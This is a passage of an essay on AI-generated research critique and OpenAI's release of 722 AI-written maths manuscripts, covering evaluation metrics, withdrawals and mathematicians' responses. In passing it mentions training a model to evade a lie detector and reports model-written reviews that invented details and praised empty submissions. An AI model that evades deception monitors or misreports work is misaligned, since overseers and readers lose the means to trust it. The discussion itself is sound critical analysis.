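| Citation | Look for relevant weaknesses in papers that this one cites and later papers that cite it | Cited |

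A "master" agent then removes duplicates, adds a short justification to each limitation and keeps the labels. The labels are useful because someone building on the paper should treat an author's admission differently from a model's inference. The authors know what happened in their experiment, but a model's inference may be wrong and needs checking against the paper.

The label "peer-review-derived" is misleading, however, because a limitation with this label need not have come from a human reviewer. The Reviewer agent reads the paper and imitates a reviewer, and Al Azher and colleagues collected the real reviews to score the system's output.

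Another language model judges each generated list by comparing its entries, in pairs, with those in a reference list that combines the limitations in the paper with those in its NeurIPS reviews. A reference limitation counts as covered if at least one generated limitation is similar to it. With GPT-4o mini, coverage was 49.4 percent from a single prompt and 64.9 percent with four agents. The smaller Llama 3 8B did best with three agents, which raised its coverage from 62 to 66.5 percent. Two people checked 100 of the judging model's decisions, and their agreement with it was 0.98 and 0.95 out of 1.

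So the judge seems good at recognising similar limitations, but coverage is a poor measure of whether a list is useful. Suppose the reference list for the lie-detector paper has four entries, and a system generates 20 limitations. If three of them match entries on the list, coverage is 75 percent, even though the other 17 match nothing. A long list of stock complaints could therefore score well. That might be why the single prompt worked better with Llama than with GPT-4o mini, which Al Azher and colleagues describe as the more powerful model.

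They also measured the reverse, the share of generated limitations that matched the reference list, which was only 36.6 percent for Llama with three agents. Asking the agents to revise their work in response to criticism raised this to 44.8 percent but reduced coverage to 53.8 percent. Al Azher and colleagues reasonably argue that an unmatched limitation may be a real one that neither authors nor reviewers noticed. It may also be false or trivial, and neither score distinguishes these cases. The coverage score also depends heavily on the method. When the judge compared the two lists as a whole, Llama's three agents scored 30 percent.

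Other evidence suggests that models can criticise a paper without understanding it. Al Azher and colleagues cite evaluations in which model-written reviews included invented details and, in some cases, gave detailed, positive feedback on empty submissions.

I think generated limitations are more useful as questions for the authors than as a finished section. A model given the lie-detector paper could easily list the fact that the team tested only two small models. It could also generate the question of whether developers could train a model to evade the detector, but only an experiment would show that the detector then catches almost nothing. It couldn't list results that the team had left out of the paper. An author who pastes the model's list into a compulsory section satisfies the rule but gives readers only what they could get by running the same model themselves.

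The Citation agent can draw on later papers, so it could add information that the original authors couldn't. Someone planning to use ghost grads in 2025 might have learned from such a tool that Rajamanoharan usually got better results with resampling. Al Azher and colleagues found that adding the agent helped GPT-4o mini but not Llama, which handled the extra text poorly. Both models were old when the paper came out, so newer ones may handle the extra text better.

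### A release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

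Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Like Anthropic's lab-meeting notice, this one statement covers everything in the release. But OpenAI also marked some results much more informatively, with a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

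About 42 percent of the main results had a computer-checked proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 had none. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors and promised to fix any mistakes quickly. A mathematician can learn that nobody has checked a proof by computer, but the warning doesn't help them find which of the unchecked proofs, if any, are wrong or where the mistakes might be.

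A computer can confirm that a Lean proof proves the statement in its file, but mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement and its assumptions are the ones they care about, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out. For example, a correct proof of Erdős's Problem 75 as published solved a problem he hadn't intended.

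### Three withdrawals in a day

The warning proved justified almost immediately, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. So a reader who wants to use one of these results also needs to know which other results it relies on and whether anyone has checked them.

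OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, and clarify assumptions and dependencies. In all, 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, were withdrawn or revised. The true error rate could be much higher, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the manuscripts.

Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Fakti.bg also cites a company representative's estimate that about half the results were published without full verification, which is a little less than the 42 percent figure implies.

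OpenAI's handling of the corrections avoids some of the problems with journal retractions. Each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap in its argument, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, much as arXiv does. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's post announcing the release, also mentions a protocol for citing the manuscripts.

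### Who will read them?

So far, mathematicians quoted in the press have mostly described sorting and checking the manuscripts rather than building on them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

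Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

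Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. The company had done something similar in August, when it published ten results, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A smaller release also gives mathematicians a better chance to read everything in it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that one result the company shared in May, a disproof of a conjecture by Erdős, had already inspired further work. That is OpenAI's own assessment, and a famous conjecture would attract attention anyway.

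Mathematicians may want another model to do the first reading. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own released models, to check one of the most prominent results. According to the article, the model's reply described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit for publication without a full expert audit. This doesn't show that the result is wrong. A model might reject a correct proof because the claim is so surprising, and a reader who can't follow the mathematics can't judge whether the warning is sound. For such a reader, a proof that a computer has checked is far more useful than a second model's opinion.

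Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The list would help mathematicians see where the model's methods tend to fail and judge how selective the release was. The 372 families from 4,000 problems don't represent a 9 percent success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

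It isn't clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, calling these problems "open" may mean only that nobody had asked them before.
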